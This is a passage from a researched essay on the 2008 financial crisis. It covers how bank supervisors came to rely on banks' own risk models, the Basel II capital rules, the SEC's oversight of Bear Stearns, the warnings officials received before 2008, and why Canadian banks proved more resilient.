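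*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern among much smaller banks, using data on 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards. This may fit cooperative banks better than the shareholder explanation does, since their members own them and they have no share price to raise.

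### Whether strong risk managers would have helped

For *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected data by hand on the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. The index reflects, among other things, how senior and well paid the chief risk officer is and how experienced and active the directors' risk committee is.

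Banks that scored well in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities issued by private firms, did less trading in derivatives and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The later journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, adds that these banks had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns in the crisis years.

Cautious banks might both appoint strong risk officers and avoid subprime mortgages, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in character between banks. The result also holds when they control for size, the quality of governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed the share price. The evidence for cause and effect is good but incomplete, because a bank that became more cautious in a particular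 year could have strengthened its risk department and cut its risks at the same time.

The two findings are compatible because the overseers had different jobs. All the experts Minton and colleagues counted were independent of management, but that formal independence did not make them cautious. They answered to shareholders, who could gain from risk. A chief risk officer's job is to prevent large losses, and the index measures whether the officer has enough standing to do it. Financial knowledge seems to help overseers do whatever their position rewards, and to reduce risk only when their job is to limit it and they have the power to refuse it.

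Neither study tested whether anyone could judge a CDO, and UBS shows why that ability also matters. Before the crisis, many of its risk controllers reported both to a risk specialist and to the head of the business they were checking. Afterwards, UBS made the chief risk officer of each business report only to the group's chief risk officer. This gave the controllers more freedom to object. But as long as the reports left out the $50 billion in hedged positions, even a fully independent controller would have had no more reason to object than anyone else.

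## American supervisors: from loan files to risk models

UBS's risk controllers could not trace a CDO back to its mortgages, so they relied on its rating. American bank examiners had once examined the loans directly. They gave this up in stages, and by 2006 they depended heavily on the banks' own controls and models. Richard Spillenkothen, who headed supervision at the Federal Reserve from 1991 to 2006, described the change in a 2010 memorandum to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

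### From loans to procedures

An examiner using the traditional method picked a sample of a bank's loans and read the files. A file typically held proof of the borrower's income, a valuation of the collateral and a record of payments. The examiner used these documents, which the bank supplied, to judge independently whether the borrower was likely to repay, and could press the bank to set money aside for doubtful loans.

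A small sample can expose a widespread problem. Suppose a bank has made 10,000 mortgages, and 5 percent of the files contain an invented income. An examiner who reads 60 files at random has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of opening at least one of these, but must still recognise that the income is invented.

The method also had weaknesses. Examiners found bad loans only after the bank had made them, and loan files were no help with derivatives or with trading positions that changed every day. Examiners therefore began to review banks' policies and procedures, reasoning that a bank with a careful approval process would make fewer bad loans. They then moved to "risk-focused" supervision, concentrating on the activities that seemed most dangerous. Finally, Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their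 loans.

| Method | What the examiner checked | What the examiner accepted from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loan sampling | Whether particular borrowers were likely to repay | The documents in the files |
| Policies and procedures | Whether the bank had sound rules and followed them | The judgement of most individual loans |
| Risk-focused supervision | Whether controls were adequate in the riskiest businesses | Much of the evidence about which businesses were riskiest |
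| Internal models | Whether the bank had built and tested its model properly | The estimate of risk itself |

Each step had a good reason, but each meant that examiners worked out less for themselves. A bank with good procedures can also hold bad assets. At AIG, the Office of Thrift Supervision criticised documentation and reporting lines but did not examine the collateral terms of the swaps.

Examiners could not have solved the problem by going back to loan files, because a mortgage CDO depended on a huge number of loans made by other firms, and the bank holding the CDO rarely had the files. They would have had to get a sample of the files from elsewhere, or ask what would happen to the bank if the loans were bad.

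In 1997 the New York Fed hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its examinations. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he recommended that examiners spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and monitor banks continuously instead of relying on one year-end examination. Beim (2014) told a Senate committee that he had wanted examiners to start with how each bank planned to make money and what risks that was likely to bring. At UBS, that approach would have led an examiner to the CDO desk, which needed a huge volume of low-margin tranches.

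Beim believed that his study had significantly affected how the New York Fed conducted examinations. If so, the change did not prevent the problems he found when he returned in 2009.

### How Basel II turned estimates into capital

Under the earlier international rules, a bank usually needed $40 million of capital for $1 billion of home mortgages, whoever the borrowers were. Basel II let large banks replace this fixed charge with a formula based on their own estimates. For mortgages, the bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year and the share of the loan it would lose if they did.

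The formula is the one given earlier for the Gaussian copula. The Basel Committee set the correlation ρ at 0.15 for mortgages and M, the state of the economy, at −3.09, a level so bad that a worse year should come only once in a thousand. Before a small scaling factor, the required capital was

loan amount × share lost × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.09√0.15) ÷ √0.85) − p].

The bank subtracted p at the end because it was supposed to cover an average year's losses with money it had already set aside. The table applies the formula to $1 billion of mortgages.

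| Estimated yearly default probability | Estimated share lost after default | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | $20.1 million |
| 0.5% | 20% | $12.5 million |
| 1% | 10% | $10.0 million |
| 0.5% | 10% | $6.2 million |

A bank that halved both estimates cut its required capital by more than two-thirds. Supervisors had to approve the bank's method first, but records from a long boom gave them little basis for disputing a low estimate. Banks gained from every reduction, and researchers later found evidence that some banks' estimates were too low.

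The case for the change was serious. The fixed capital charge was the same for a safe mortgage as for a risky one, so a bank could raise its return by choosing the risky one without needing more capital. A bank also knew its borrowers better than any supervisor did. But the rule used the bank's own knowledge to set a limit on that bank, and some economists outside the agencies objected to this before the rule was adopted.

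Spillenkothen thought that Basel II had misdirected supervisors. The American agencies adopted their final rule only in December 2007, so Basel II did not lower the required capital of American commercial banks during the boom. Its main harm at those banks before the crisis was therefore that it took up supervisors' time and attention. They spent years preparing to judge how precisely a bank's model measured risk, when they most needed to know whether the bank could survive if the model was wrong.

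### The SEC and Bear Stearns

The big investment banks adopted Basel II sooner. By joining the SEC's voluntary programme, they could calculate their capital with their own models. Bear Stearns joined in November 2005. After it collapsed, the SEC's Office of Inspector General audited the programme. According to its report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the firm's own data showed that it had met the capital requirement the whole time, including in its last week.

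Bear Stearns had to hold capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. Its total assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in their value would have wiped the capital out. Bear could meet the requirement only if the rules counted its assets, on average, at about a third of their value or less. The comparison is rough, because the two ratios can define capital differently, but it shows how much the firm's apparent safety depended on the risk weights.

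Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, blamed the collapse on inadequate capital and the lack of limits on debt. He preferred the SEC's older rule for securities dealers. That rule capped a dealer's debt at 15 times its net capital, but a dealer could choose a test based on a minimum amount of capital instead. The older rule also covered only the dealer, not the rest of its group, so it is doubtful that keeping it would have restrained Bear as a whole.

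Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed a loss of confidence for Bear's collapse. Bear's reserve of cash and easily sold assets had grown from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008. The SEC required each firm to hold enough of these assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing (loans without collateral). It assumed that lenders would still accept good collateral, perhaps on worse terms. In March 2008, lenders refused to lend to Bear even against securities worth more than the loan. The SEC said no regulatory model then in use had included this possibility.

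SEC staff also knew, before Bear joined the programme, that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded the firm's internal limits. They knew its leverage was high, and they learned that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. They also saw that the firm was slow to review its mortgage models and was unable or unwilling to update them when conditions changed. The SEC made no effort to limit Bear's mortgage holdings or leverage, and missed chances to press it on the other weaknesses.

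The SEC's staff were right on these points but did not act. They seem to have done less to examine what a collapse would look like. The inspector general's office found no record that the staff had discussed with Bear Stearns a scenario in which the mortgage market froze while mortgages went bad. It recommended that the staff be more sceptical of firms' risk models and help firms develop scenarios nobody had yet considered.

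Cox accepted that the programme had been too weak. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms could withdraw whenever they liked. But Kyle found no sign that the staff had required Bear to raise capital before March 2008, or even pressed it informally to do so. The staff acted as if they had no mandate to ask for more while Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent. Because the ratio was calculated from Bear's own models, relying on it made it harder for them to object, even though they had other reasons to think the firm was taking too much risk.

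The programme also had only about 25 staff. Three monitors covered each firm, mainly through meetings, informal discussions and the firm's own filings. The SEC approved four of the five investment banks, including Bear, before completing its inspections. Its rule assigned critical work on risk controls to external auditors, but the SEC let the firms' internal auditors do it instead.

The audit did not try to determine why Bear collapsed, so it cannot show that firmer supervision would have saved the firm. By March 2008 it was probably too late for new capital rules to help. Pressing Bear in 2006 to reduce its debt and mortgage holdings would have had a better chance of working, and the staff already knew about both by then.

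### Fifty examiners inside one bank

The supervisors of the largest commercial banks had far more people. One bank could have 50 or more resident examiners, who worked there full time, and the agencies also employed economists and modelling specialists. Figures in the Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) imply that the New York Fed had about 530 positions in bank supervision before an expansion in 2009, about 230 of them in its risk management section.

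These numbers are evidence against the claim that supervisors lacked the expertise to understand modern banks. The examiners may still have been unable to value a CDO, and someone who can check a model's mathematics may know little about mortgage lending. But, as at AIG, the examiners could have worked out what a large fall in CDO prices would do to the bank without valuing the CDOs themselves.

Hiring people from banks was not enough either. The New York Fed added almost 100 positions in 2009, an increase of 18 percent, and many of the recruits had valuable industry experience. But the Federal Reserve's review team warned that they might need time to develop "a supervisory perspective". A former trader, for example, may know exactly how a product works but have little practice in challenging the people who sell it.

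Spillenkothen blamed group-think for keeping supervisors from questioning their shared beliefs about markets and about banks' ability to manage their own risks. Adding specialists to such an agency may help little. If they all assume that a large bank understands its own positions, they will examine how carefully it runs its model but won't ask whether the positions are too big.

He also argued that supervisors might have reduced the damage by using their existing powers rigorously. They could already lower a bank's examination rating, require it to hold more capital than the general minimum, and order it to stop unsafe practices. They did not need Basel II or a better model of mortgage defaults to do this, but they had to be willing to act against a bank that was reporting record profits and met every published requirement.

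Spillenkothen was judging, with hindsight, a system he had helped to run. An explanation based on shared beliefs spreads the blame widely, which suits a former head of supervision. His argument about existing tools is more persuasive because it counts against him: he had been in charge of many of the people who could have used them. But he could only estimate what firmer supervision would have achieved, and memory tends to make old warning signs look clearer than they were.

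Beim had reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier. William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, invited him back in the late spring of 2009 to study systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some firms will bring down others. Beim said he could ask anyone any question, and he had no reason to soften the report because it was meant to stay inside the bank. According to PropertyCasualty360, his 27-page report found a culture of groupthink, in which managers sought consensus before they acted, which weakened examiners' findings.

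An examiner may understand a bank's position well and write a clear warning, which several managers then turn into a mild request for better documentation as they agree on the wording. The bank's directors never see the original. Officials who later review the files may conclude that nobody understood the danger, even though the examiner did.

Beim's report is unusually candid because he wrote it for the institution he was criticising, not for the public. However, he studied only one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, and he interviewed its staff after the crisis, when they had reason to remember doubts that their managers had overruled. Analysts at the New York Fed had also warned bluntly about AIG, although the New York Fed did not supervise it.

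British supervisors moved in the same direction with much smaller teams. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), describes how the British regulator supervised RBS, which needed £45.5 billion of government capital. In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the agency was not heavy-handed, noting that only six people supervised HSBC, another giant bank. The RBS team was about the same size. It held 511 meetings with the bank between 2005 and October 2008, but relied on assurances from managers and control staff and did little testing of its own. In 2005 supervisors worried about RBS's commercial property lending and considered a cap, but decided that growth was a matter for the bank's board. From 2006 the FSA gave banks that seemed well run a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision. It listed 42 issues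 for RBS to address in 2005 and only 16 in October 2007, the month RBS and its partners completed their ruinous takeover of ABN Amro. The FSA later blamed political demands for a "light touch" and a widespread belief that markets corrected themselves. It had an interest in sharing the blame with politicians, but it also admitted that its senior managers had designed a deficient approach and that the RBS team had largely done what those managers expected.

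## Warnings before 2008 and whether the blindness came gradually

Long before 2007, several people warned officials that parts of the financial system were dangerous. Some warned generally about derivatives or excessive credit, while a few described how the losses would arise. The specific warnings are better evidence of how well people could understand the system, because they show what someone could work out from the information available at the time.

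### Brooksley Born and the derivatives law of 2000

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures markets, asked for public comments on derivatives that firms traded privately with one another. Its request, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, proposed no rules. In a press release (CFTC, 1998), the agency's chair, Brooksley Born, justified the review by pointing to "substantial changes" in the market over the previous few years.

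The same day, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt opposed the release in a joint statement that expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction (Treasury Office of Public Affairs, 1998). They also feared that the release would cast doubt on existing contracts. That fear was reasonable, because American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. A firm losing money on a swap might have claimed that the swap was an illegal future and refused to pay.

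The Treasury then proposed a law to restrain the CFTC. Summers argued for it in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, and Born argued against it in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998). According to InvestmentNews, Representative Jim Leach said that the CFTC, which Congress had set up mainly to oversee agricultural markets, knew less about financial derivatives than the agencies opposing it. He may have been right, but those agencies were not offering to regulate the market themselves.

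That September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and a group of banks rescued it. Two committee chairmen in Congress asked the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, to study the market. One of the chairmen later told a Senate hearing that the request was made because of the turmoil of 1998 and the prospect that the CFTC might regulate on its own. Born left the CFTC in 1999, and the group's findings that autumn were unanimous. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives between large firms from regulation.

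Born warned in general terms about a large market that no agency was watching. She did not predict mortgage CDOs, and AIG did not sell its first swap on the kind that ruined it until 2004. Rules on reporting or collateral might still have exposed AIG's position or limited its size. After 2000 the CFTC had no authority to examine these swaps, so its failure to do so doesn't show whether its staff could have understood them.

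### The 2001 response to Basel II

*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) was much more specific. It responded to the Basel Committee's request for comments on its plan to let banks use their own models to set more of their capital requirements.

Their main objection was that these models treated risk like the weather, which a forecast does not change. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices can make them all sell at once, which pushes prices down further. They cited October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as many firms abandoned the same trade. Simulations suggested that VaR rules could cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened, because the rules stopped bolder firms from buying what others had to sell.

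They also warned that VaR can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than its parts. Suppose a loan has a 0.8 percent chance of losing $100 million. Its 99 percent VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent. Two such loans that default independently have a 1.6 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is $100 million. A single loan of twice the size would still have a VaR of zero, despite a 0.8 percent chance of losing $200 million. A bank can therefore lower its VaR by concentrating its risk in unlikely disasters. UBS's thinly hedged super-senior tranches had the same property.

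Daníelsson and colleagues also saw the gap in understanding between banks and their supervisors. Banks had hired teams of statisticians and risk specialists, and supervisors could not match them in money or staff. The group thought large developed countries might manage to train enough people but poorer ones probably would not. This was too hopeful about the rich countries, where the largest failures occurred, although supervisors there often had the staff but did not use them to ask the right questions.

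The Basel Committee kept internal models at the centre of the final agreement. Others had also objected. In *The Supervisory Approach*, for example, Ward (2002) criticised supervisors' growing reliance on banks' own estimates of risk. But the crisis did not fully test the critics' case against Basel II, because the agreement took effect only in 2007 even in the European Union, as Petrou points out in *Don't Blame the Whole Mess on Basel II*. The 2001 critique is most accurate about VaR and credit ratings, which supervisors were already using to set capital.

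### White and Rajan on hidden risk

William White was the chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. From 2003 he and his colleague Claudio Borio argued publicly that low inflation could hide dangerous growth in credit and asset prices, and that central banks should raise interest rates to restrain it. Greenspan's Federal Reserve held that nobody could identify a bubble reliably and that it was better to deal with the damage after one burst. White was right about the credit boom, but an examiner could not have used his warning to find a bad position at a particular bank.

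Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, came closer to describing the mechanism in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, which that year honoured Greenspan's career. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that investment managers had reason to take risks that rarely go wrong but are ruinous when they do, because high returns attracted more new money than poor returns drove away. A manager who guaranteed other people's debts would collect premiums in most years and appear to earn a high return without risk. AIG was building up this kind of position at the time.

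Rajan added that managers would copy one another, because they would not lose their jobs for failing along with everyone else, and that low interest rates would make both habits worse. He worried most that banks might be unable to supply cash to others in a crisis, because they had come to depend on easy trading to hedge their own positions. He thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" had risen but was still small.

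Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He said that new financial products had spread risk and made the system more resilient. Banks had kept lending through the stock market falls and defaults of 2001 to 2003. Most fund managers worked for institutions that wanted to protect their reputations, so he expected those institutions to restrain them without new rules on pay. He also noted that Japan, which had relied most on traditional bank lending, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any rich country in the previous fifteen years.

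Twenty years of fairly calm data supported Kohn. Rajan replied that such data are weak evidence about rare disasters: "The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk." He admitted that nobody would know whether his worries were serious until a shock tested the system. He also got an important detail wrong. He thought that banks selling mortgages typically kept the part that takes the first losses, but the worst losses at UBS and Citigroup came from the part that takes losses last.

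### Gramlich and the subprime lenders

Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor from 1997 to 2005, warned about the subprime loans themselves. Around 2000 he suggested to Greenspan that the Federal Reserve send examiners into consumer-finance companies owned by the banking groups it supervised, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Blaming Greenspan* (2007). Greenspan "was opposed to it, so I didn't really pursue it", Gramlich later told the newspaper. ProPublica reported that Greenspan said he did not recall the conversation. In May 2004 Gramlich said publicly that subprime lending had led to more missed payments, more foreclosures and, in some cases, abuse, according to Krugman's *A Catastrophe Foretold* (2007).

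Gramlich's remedy was practical because examiners could read loan files without a model of correlated defaults. But it would have covered only part of the market. *Fed Shrugged as Subprime Crisis Spread*, a *New York Times* article from December 2007, notes that many mortgage lenders answered to no federal agency. Gramlich was worried mainly about borrowers, and he did not predict a banking crisis or say where the losses would end up. The economist Dean Baker admired Gramlich but disputed the claim that he had seen the subprime problem before anyone else. Baker wrote that others had also recognised it clearly but received less attention from the press.

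### What the supervisors themselves noticed

In 2005 the Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, also studied whether CDOs and credit default swaps were creating dangerous concentrations of risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* summarises their answer as "probably not". The supervisors found no "hidden concentrations" and called the credit risk "quite modest". They were reassured that the specialist bond insurers had "invested heavily in obtaining the relevant expertise".

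The Joint Forum had asked the right question, and had sensibly told firms to understand the rating agencies' models and to check that sellers of protection could pay. But it trusted the bond insurers largely because of their reputation and because it assumed that other supervisors, rating agencies and investors were watching them. A better test would have been to add up each seller's promises and compare the total with its capital after a large fall in CDO prices.

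After the energy company Enron used complex transactions to disguise its debts, a Senate subcommittee asked American agencies in January 2003 to issue joint guidance on such transactions by June. The agencies did not finish until January 2007. Industry groups had called the first draft too broad, and the final nine-page statement excluded standard mortgage securities and some CDOs. The agencies explained that these products were "familiar to participants in the financial markets" and had "well-established track records".

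Excluding these CDOs from the guidance probably did little damage by itself. The guidance was meant to stop banks from helping clients deceive investors or evade tax, so including CDOs would not have forced anyone to calculate losses on them. The exclusion is more useful as evidence that the agencies considered these CDOs a familiar product six months before the mass downgrades.

### The investors who bet against mortgages

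A few investors studied the same products and concluded that they would fail. Michael Burry, a doctor turned hedge fund manager, noticed that many subprime loans had low payments for two years and then became much more expensive. Borrowers would then have to refinance, which they could do only if house prices had risen. By mid-2005 he had bought credit default swaps on billions of dollars of mortgage securities and the debts of housing-related companies, including AIG. Steve Eisman, another fund manager, reasoned similarly about refinancing.

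Sihan Shu of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. could see the correlation problem in CDOs from a list of where the borrowers lived. Each mortgage security already held loans from California, Florida, New York and other states, so pooling many of them produced roughly the same mixture of states. Shu told the Commission that "there was not much diversification in CDOs".

Shu reportedly came to Paulson from Lehman Brothers, where he had co-written a report in April 2005. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) quotes the report's finding that new BBB subprime securities risked a downgrade if growth in house prices slowed to 5 percent by the end of the year, even though prices would still be rising. In early 2007 the consensus forecast for losses on subprime pools was 3 to 5 percent, and losses of about 8 percent would wipe out the average BBB tranche. If those tranches failed together,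 a CDO built from them could become worthless when pool losses reached about twice the forecast.

Cordell and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argue that "everything was public and, therefore, knowable at any time". Investors could use commercial software to trace most CDOs to the underlying loans, which rebuts the claim that the banks had kept the essential data secret. But they also describe how hard it was, years later, just to identify the CDOs and standardise their records. Lenders had also recorded false borrower incomes, so even complete data could mislead. A supervisor could have learned enough to be worried without being able to value every tranche.

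Other hedge funds profited without predicting a crash. They bought a CDO's riskiest tranche, which paid well as long as borrowers kept paying, and used swaps to bet against safer tranches. If defaults came in a wave, the gains on the swaps would exceed the loss on the tranche. According to the Commission's survey, such funds bought more than half of the riskiest tranches of CDOs issued in the second half of 2006. They needed to see that sellers underpriced protection because they underestimated how likely defaults were to happen together, but they didn't need to know when house prices would fall.

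### Hindsight and false alarms

These successes make the crisis look easier to foresee than it was. Investors who bet against housing too early paid premiums for years, and few people have heard of those who gave up. The warnings officials remember are also the ones that came true. In the mid-2000s many economists feared that America's trade deficit would make the dollar collapse, but the dollar rose when the crisis came. Even good warnings could look wrong for years. The Office of Thrift Supervision said it had been warning about subprime lending since June 1998, and an official reviewing that record in 2004 would have seen six years in which the market mostly grew.

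Greenspan told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that regulators "cannot identify the timing of a crisis" or its exact location and size, according to Worth's *Lessons From the Fall*. He is right about timing, but supervisors do not need a date to check whether a bank would survive a large fall in house prices. If the alarm is false, checking takes only a few weeks of work, while banning a product is far more expensive. Officials could reasonably have refused to ban CDOs on Shu's evidence, but it is harder to excuse them for not calculating whether banks would survive such a fall.

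Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, gives a different reason to doubt that stricter American regulation would have prevented the crisis. Europe had a credit bubble too, and lenders came to demand less extra interest for risk on many kinds of debt besides mortgages. The European boom would probably have continued even if Greenspan had adopted Gramlich's plan in full.

### When understanding was lost

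The warnings show that some people understood the risks, but not whether supervisors, boards and rating agencies had once understood them and then lost the ability. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Understanding eroded over decades | Earlier examiners worked out for themselves what later ones accepted from banks |
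| It broke as subprime CDOs grew after about 2003 | Overseers judged the earlier CDOs well |
| It never existed | Overseers misjudged even the first CDOs |
| It decayed slowly, and people discovered this suddenly in August 2007 | Many overseers learned of old gaps within a few weeks |

Nobody gave examiners the same CDO in 1990, 2000 and 2006 and compared their answers, so this section relies on weaker evidence about whether their understanding declined gradually, starting with data on the market. The figures below come from Cordell and colleagues and cover publicly traded CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities. Mezzanine CDOs held mainly BBB-rated securities. The last column combines losses up to March 2011 with those the researchers still expected.

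| Year issued | All CDOs ($ billion) | Mezzanine CDOs ($ billion) | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 26% |
| 2001 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 21% |
| 2002 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 21% |
| 2003 | 25.6 | 15.8 | 29% |
| 2004 | 58.6 | 22.6 | 44% |
| 2005 | 108.9 | 43.6 | 57% |
| 2006 | 231.7 | 110.1 | 72% |
| 2007 | 176.8 | 73.8 | 84% |

Counts that include CDOs of corporate debt are larger. O'Reilly's *Growth of the CDO Market* gives $431 billion worldwide for 2006. By 2010 the worldwide total had fallen to $8 billion, according to SIFMA's *Research Quarterly 4Q 2010* (2010).

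At first sight, the table supports a break after 2003. Issuance grew ninefold in three years, and losses were higher for each successive year of issue. The contents of these CDOs also changed. The first ones held aircraft leases, mobile-home loans and other varied debts, with only about a fifth in mortgage-related securities. When several of those sectors did badly around 2001, managers turned to subprime mortgages, which, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they "believed they understood". The agencies assumed low correlation, which made more sense for the earlier mix of debts.

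But the rising losses do not measure falling understanding, because loans made near the peak of house prices would have done worse even if everyone's skill had stayed the same. Cordell and colleagues found that a CDO issued in 2006 lost about 43 percentage points more than one from 1999 or 2000, after allowing for its structure and contents, which suggests that timing mattered a great deal. Mezzanine CDOs also made up a smaller share of the market in 2006 (48 percent) than in 2003 (62 percent). The growth after 2003 explains why a mistake about correlation became so costly, but it doesn't show that overseers had understood CDOs before then.

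The evidence better supports the view that most overseers never understood mortgage CDOs than that they once did and lost that understanding. CDOs issued from 1999 to 2002 lost a fifth or more of their value. Even the senior AAA tranches from 1999 and 2000 lost about 4 percent on average, far more than Moody's limit on expected losses for that rating. These figures overstate the original error, because managers could replace old securities with new subprime ones, which caused some of the losses. Still, there is no record of a supervisor independently valuing a mortgage CDO correctly in the early years, and the Office of Thrift Supervision did not know about AIG's swaps at first.

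That explanation fits VaR badly. The Basel Committee understood VaR's weaknesses in 1996 and set its multiplier to allow for them. Five years later it was planning to give banks' models a larger role, despite detailed objections. Supervisors also read fewer loan files and came to rely on banks' procedures and models. This is good evidence that independent checking eroded over decades, but weaker evidence that examiners became less able. More than a thousand American savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the older methods were still common, so reading loan files had not guaranteed good supervision.

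Evidence from the banks supports the idea of a sudden discovery in August 2007. UBS's leaders learned of their problem on 6 August, and Citigroup's say they found out in September. Some of the information had appeared earlier, since from January 2006 an index called the ABX gave investors a market price for protection on subprime securities. Gorton argues that the chain of securities had spread risk in a way that let nobody see where it lay, and that the index brought scattered information together and revealed it. His account explains how opinion could change quickly although the loans had been bad for years.

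Supervisors made the discovery more gradually. In September 2008, the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision still had no idea how much AIG might owe on its swaps, although investors had been watching the ABX for more than two and a half years.

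## Why Canadian and Australian banks fared better

During the crisis, supervisors in Canada and Australia were less surprised by what their banks held than supervisors in the United States and Europe. No large bank failed in either country, and neither government had to put capital into one. The evidence suggests that this was because Canadian and Australian banks held less complex finance, rather than because their supervisors understood it better, although supervisors in both countries also did some things well.

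### Canada's cap on leverage

Canada's Parliament created the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) in 1987, two years after the country's first bank failures since 1923. OSFI supervises all the major banks, and those banks own the large securities dealers. In *Testimony of W Edmund Clark* (2009), Clark, the chief executive of the Canadian bank TD, told American senators that Canada therefore had no equivalent of Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers. He said Canadian banks had written down about C$18 billion, mostly at their dealers, and had absorbed the losses with profits from ordinary customers.

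OSFI also limited how many dollars of assets a bank could hold for each dollar of capital. The Bank of Canada's *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage* (2009) gives the history. The average ratio at the major banks peaked at about 40 in 1980. The authorities set a limit of 30 in 1982 and 20 in 1991. From 2000, a bank in good standing could go up to 23 if it showed, among other things, that its risks were not unduly concentrated. If a bank exceeded its higher limit, OSFI lowered the limit and made the bank stay under it for a year before asking for an increase again.

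At a ratio of 20, a bank's capital can absorb a loss of 5 percent of its assets. A supervisor can enforce the limit by adding up the assets, without judging how risky each one is. Most other countries relied on capital rules that weighted assets by risk. The table shows how far the two kinds of measure diverged between the end of 2003 and the third quarter of 2007.

| Large banks | Change in risk-weighted assets per unit of core capital | Change in total assets per unit of shareholders' equity |
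|---|---|---|
| Canada | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| US commercial banks | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| US investment banks | not available | +8.1 |
| United Kingdom | +0.2 | +7.0 |
| Continental Europe | +1.5 | +5.9 |

In Britain and continental Europe, the risk-weighted measure barely moved while assets grew much faster than shareholders' equity. British leverage fell, however, when calculated with core capital instead of shareholders' equity. The general pattern still fits UBS and Bear Stearns, whose models classified many of their assets as nearly safe.

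It is less clear how much the cap contributed to Canada's success. American commercial banks also had a leverage limit, and their leverage hardly changed, yet Citigroup needed rescuing. Clark testified that the risk-weighted rule, rather than the cap, generally restrained Canadian banks. The Bank of Canada replies that the cap could influence banks before they reached it, because they kept a margin below it and some quickly widened that margin when it became too thin. This is reasonable evidence that the cap slowed borrowing in the boom, but it cannot show what Canadian banks would have bought without the cap.

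### A study of 72 banks

Ratnovski and Huang (2009), in *Why Have Canadian Banks Been More Resilient*, studied the 72 commercial banks in rich countries that had more than €100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They tested how well three ratios from each bank's accounts (equity to assets, easily sold assets to debt, and deposits to assets) predicted the fall in its share price from January 2007 to January 2009 and whether its government had to step in.

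Deposits were the most reliable predictor of how well a bank fared. Households with insured savings rarely rush to withdraw them, whereas professional lenders can refuse to renew a loan overnight. Canadian banks relied unusually heavily on deposits but were otherwise much like banks elsewhere. More equity did not consistently help, but having too little was dangerous. In one version of the analysis, share prices fell about 22 percentage points further at banks whose equity was below 4 percent of assets, and about 13 points further at banks whose deposits were below 50 percent.

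Ratnovski and Huang published figures for individual banks in a chapter of *Canada* (Estevão, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2009), an International Monetary Fund staff paper.

| Bank | Equity as share of assets, 2006 | Deposits as share of assets, 2006 | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large Canadian banks | 4.1–5.7% | 65–71% | 42–54% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 8.6% | 47% | 50% |
| Citigroup | 6.4% | 38% | 94% |
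| Royal Bank of Scotland | 5.2% | 59% | 96% |
| Washington Mutual | 8.5% | 75% | 100% |

Washington Mutual, an American mortgage lender, failed despite having more deposits and more equity for its size than any of the Canadian banks. Royal Bank of Scotland had a higher equity ratio than four of the five Canadian banks. The three ratios leave out what a bank did with its money, and even the version with the 4 and 50 percent thresholds explained only about a third of the variation in share prices. Ratnovski and Huang name limited exposure to American assets as another key reason for Canada's resilience. They also credit regulation, but their statistics don't measure how well supervisors understood the banks.

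### Mortgages that stayed with the banks

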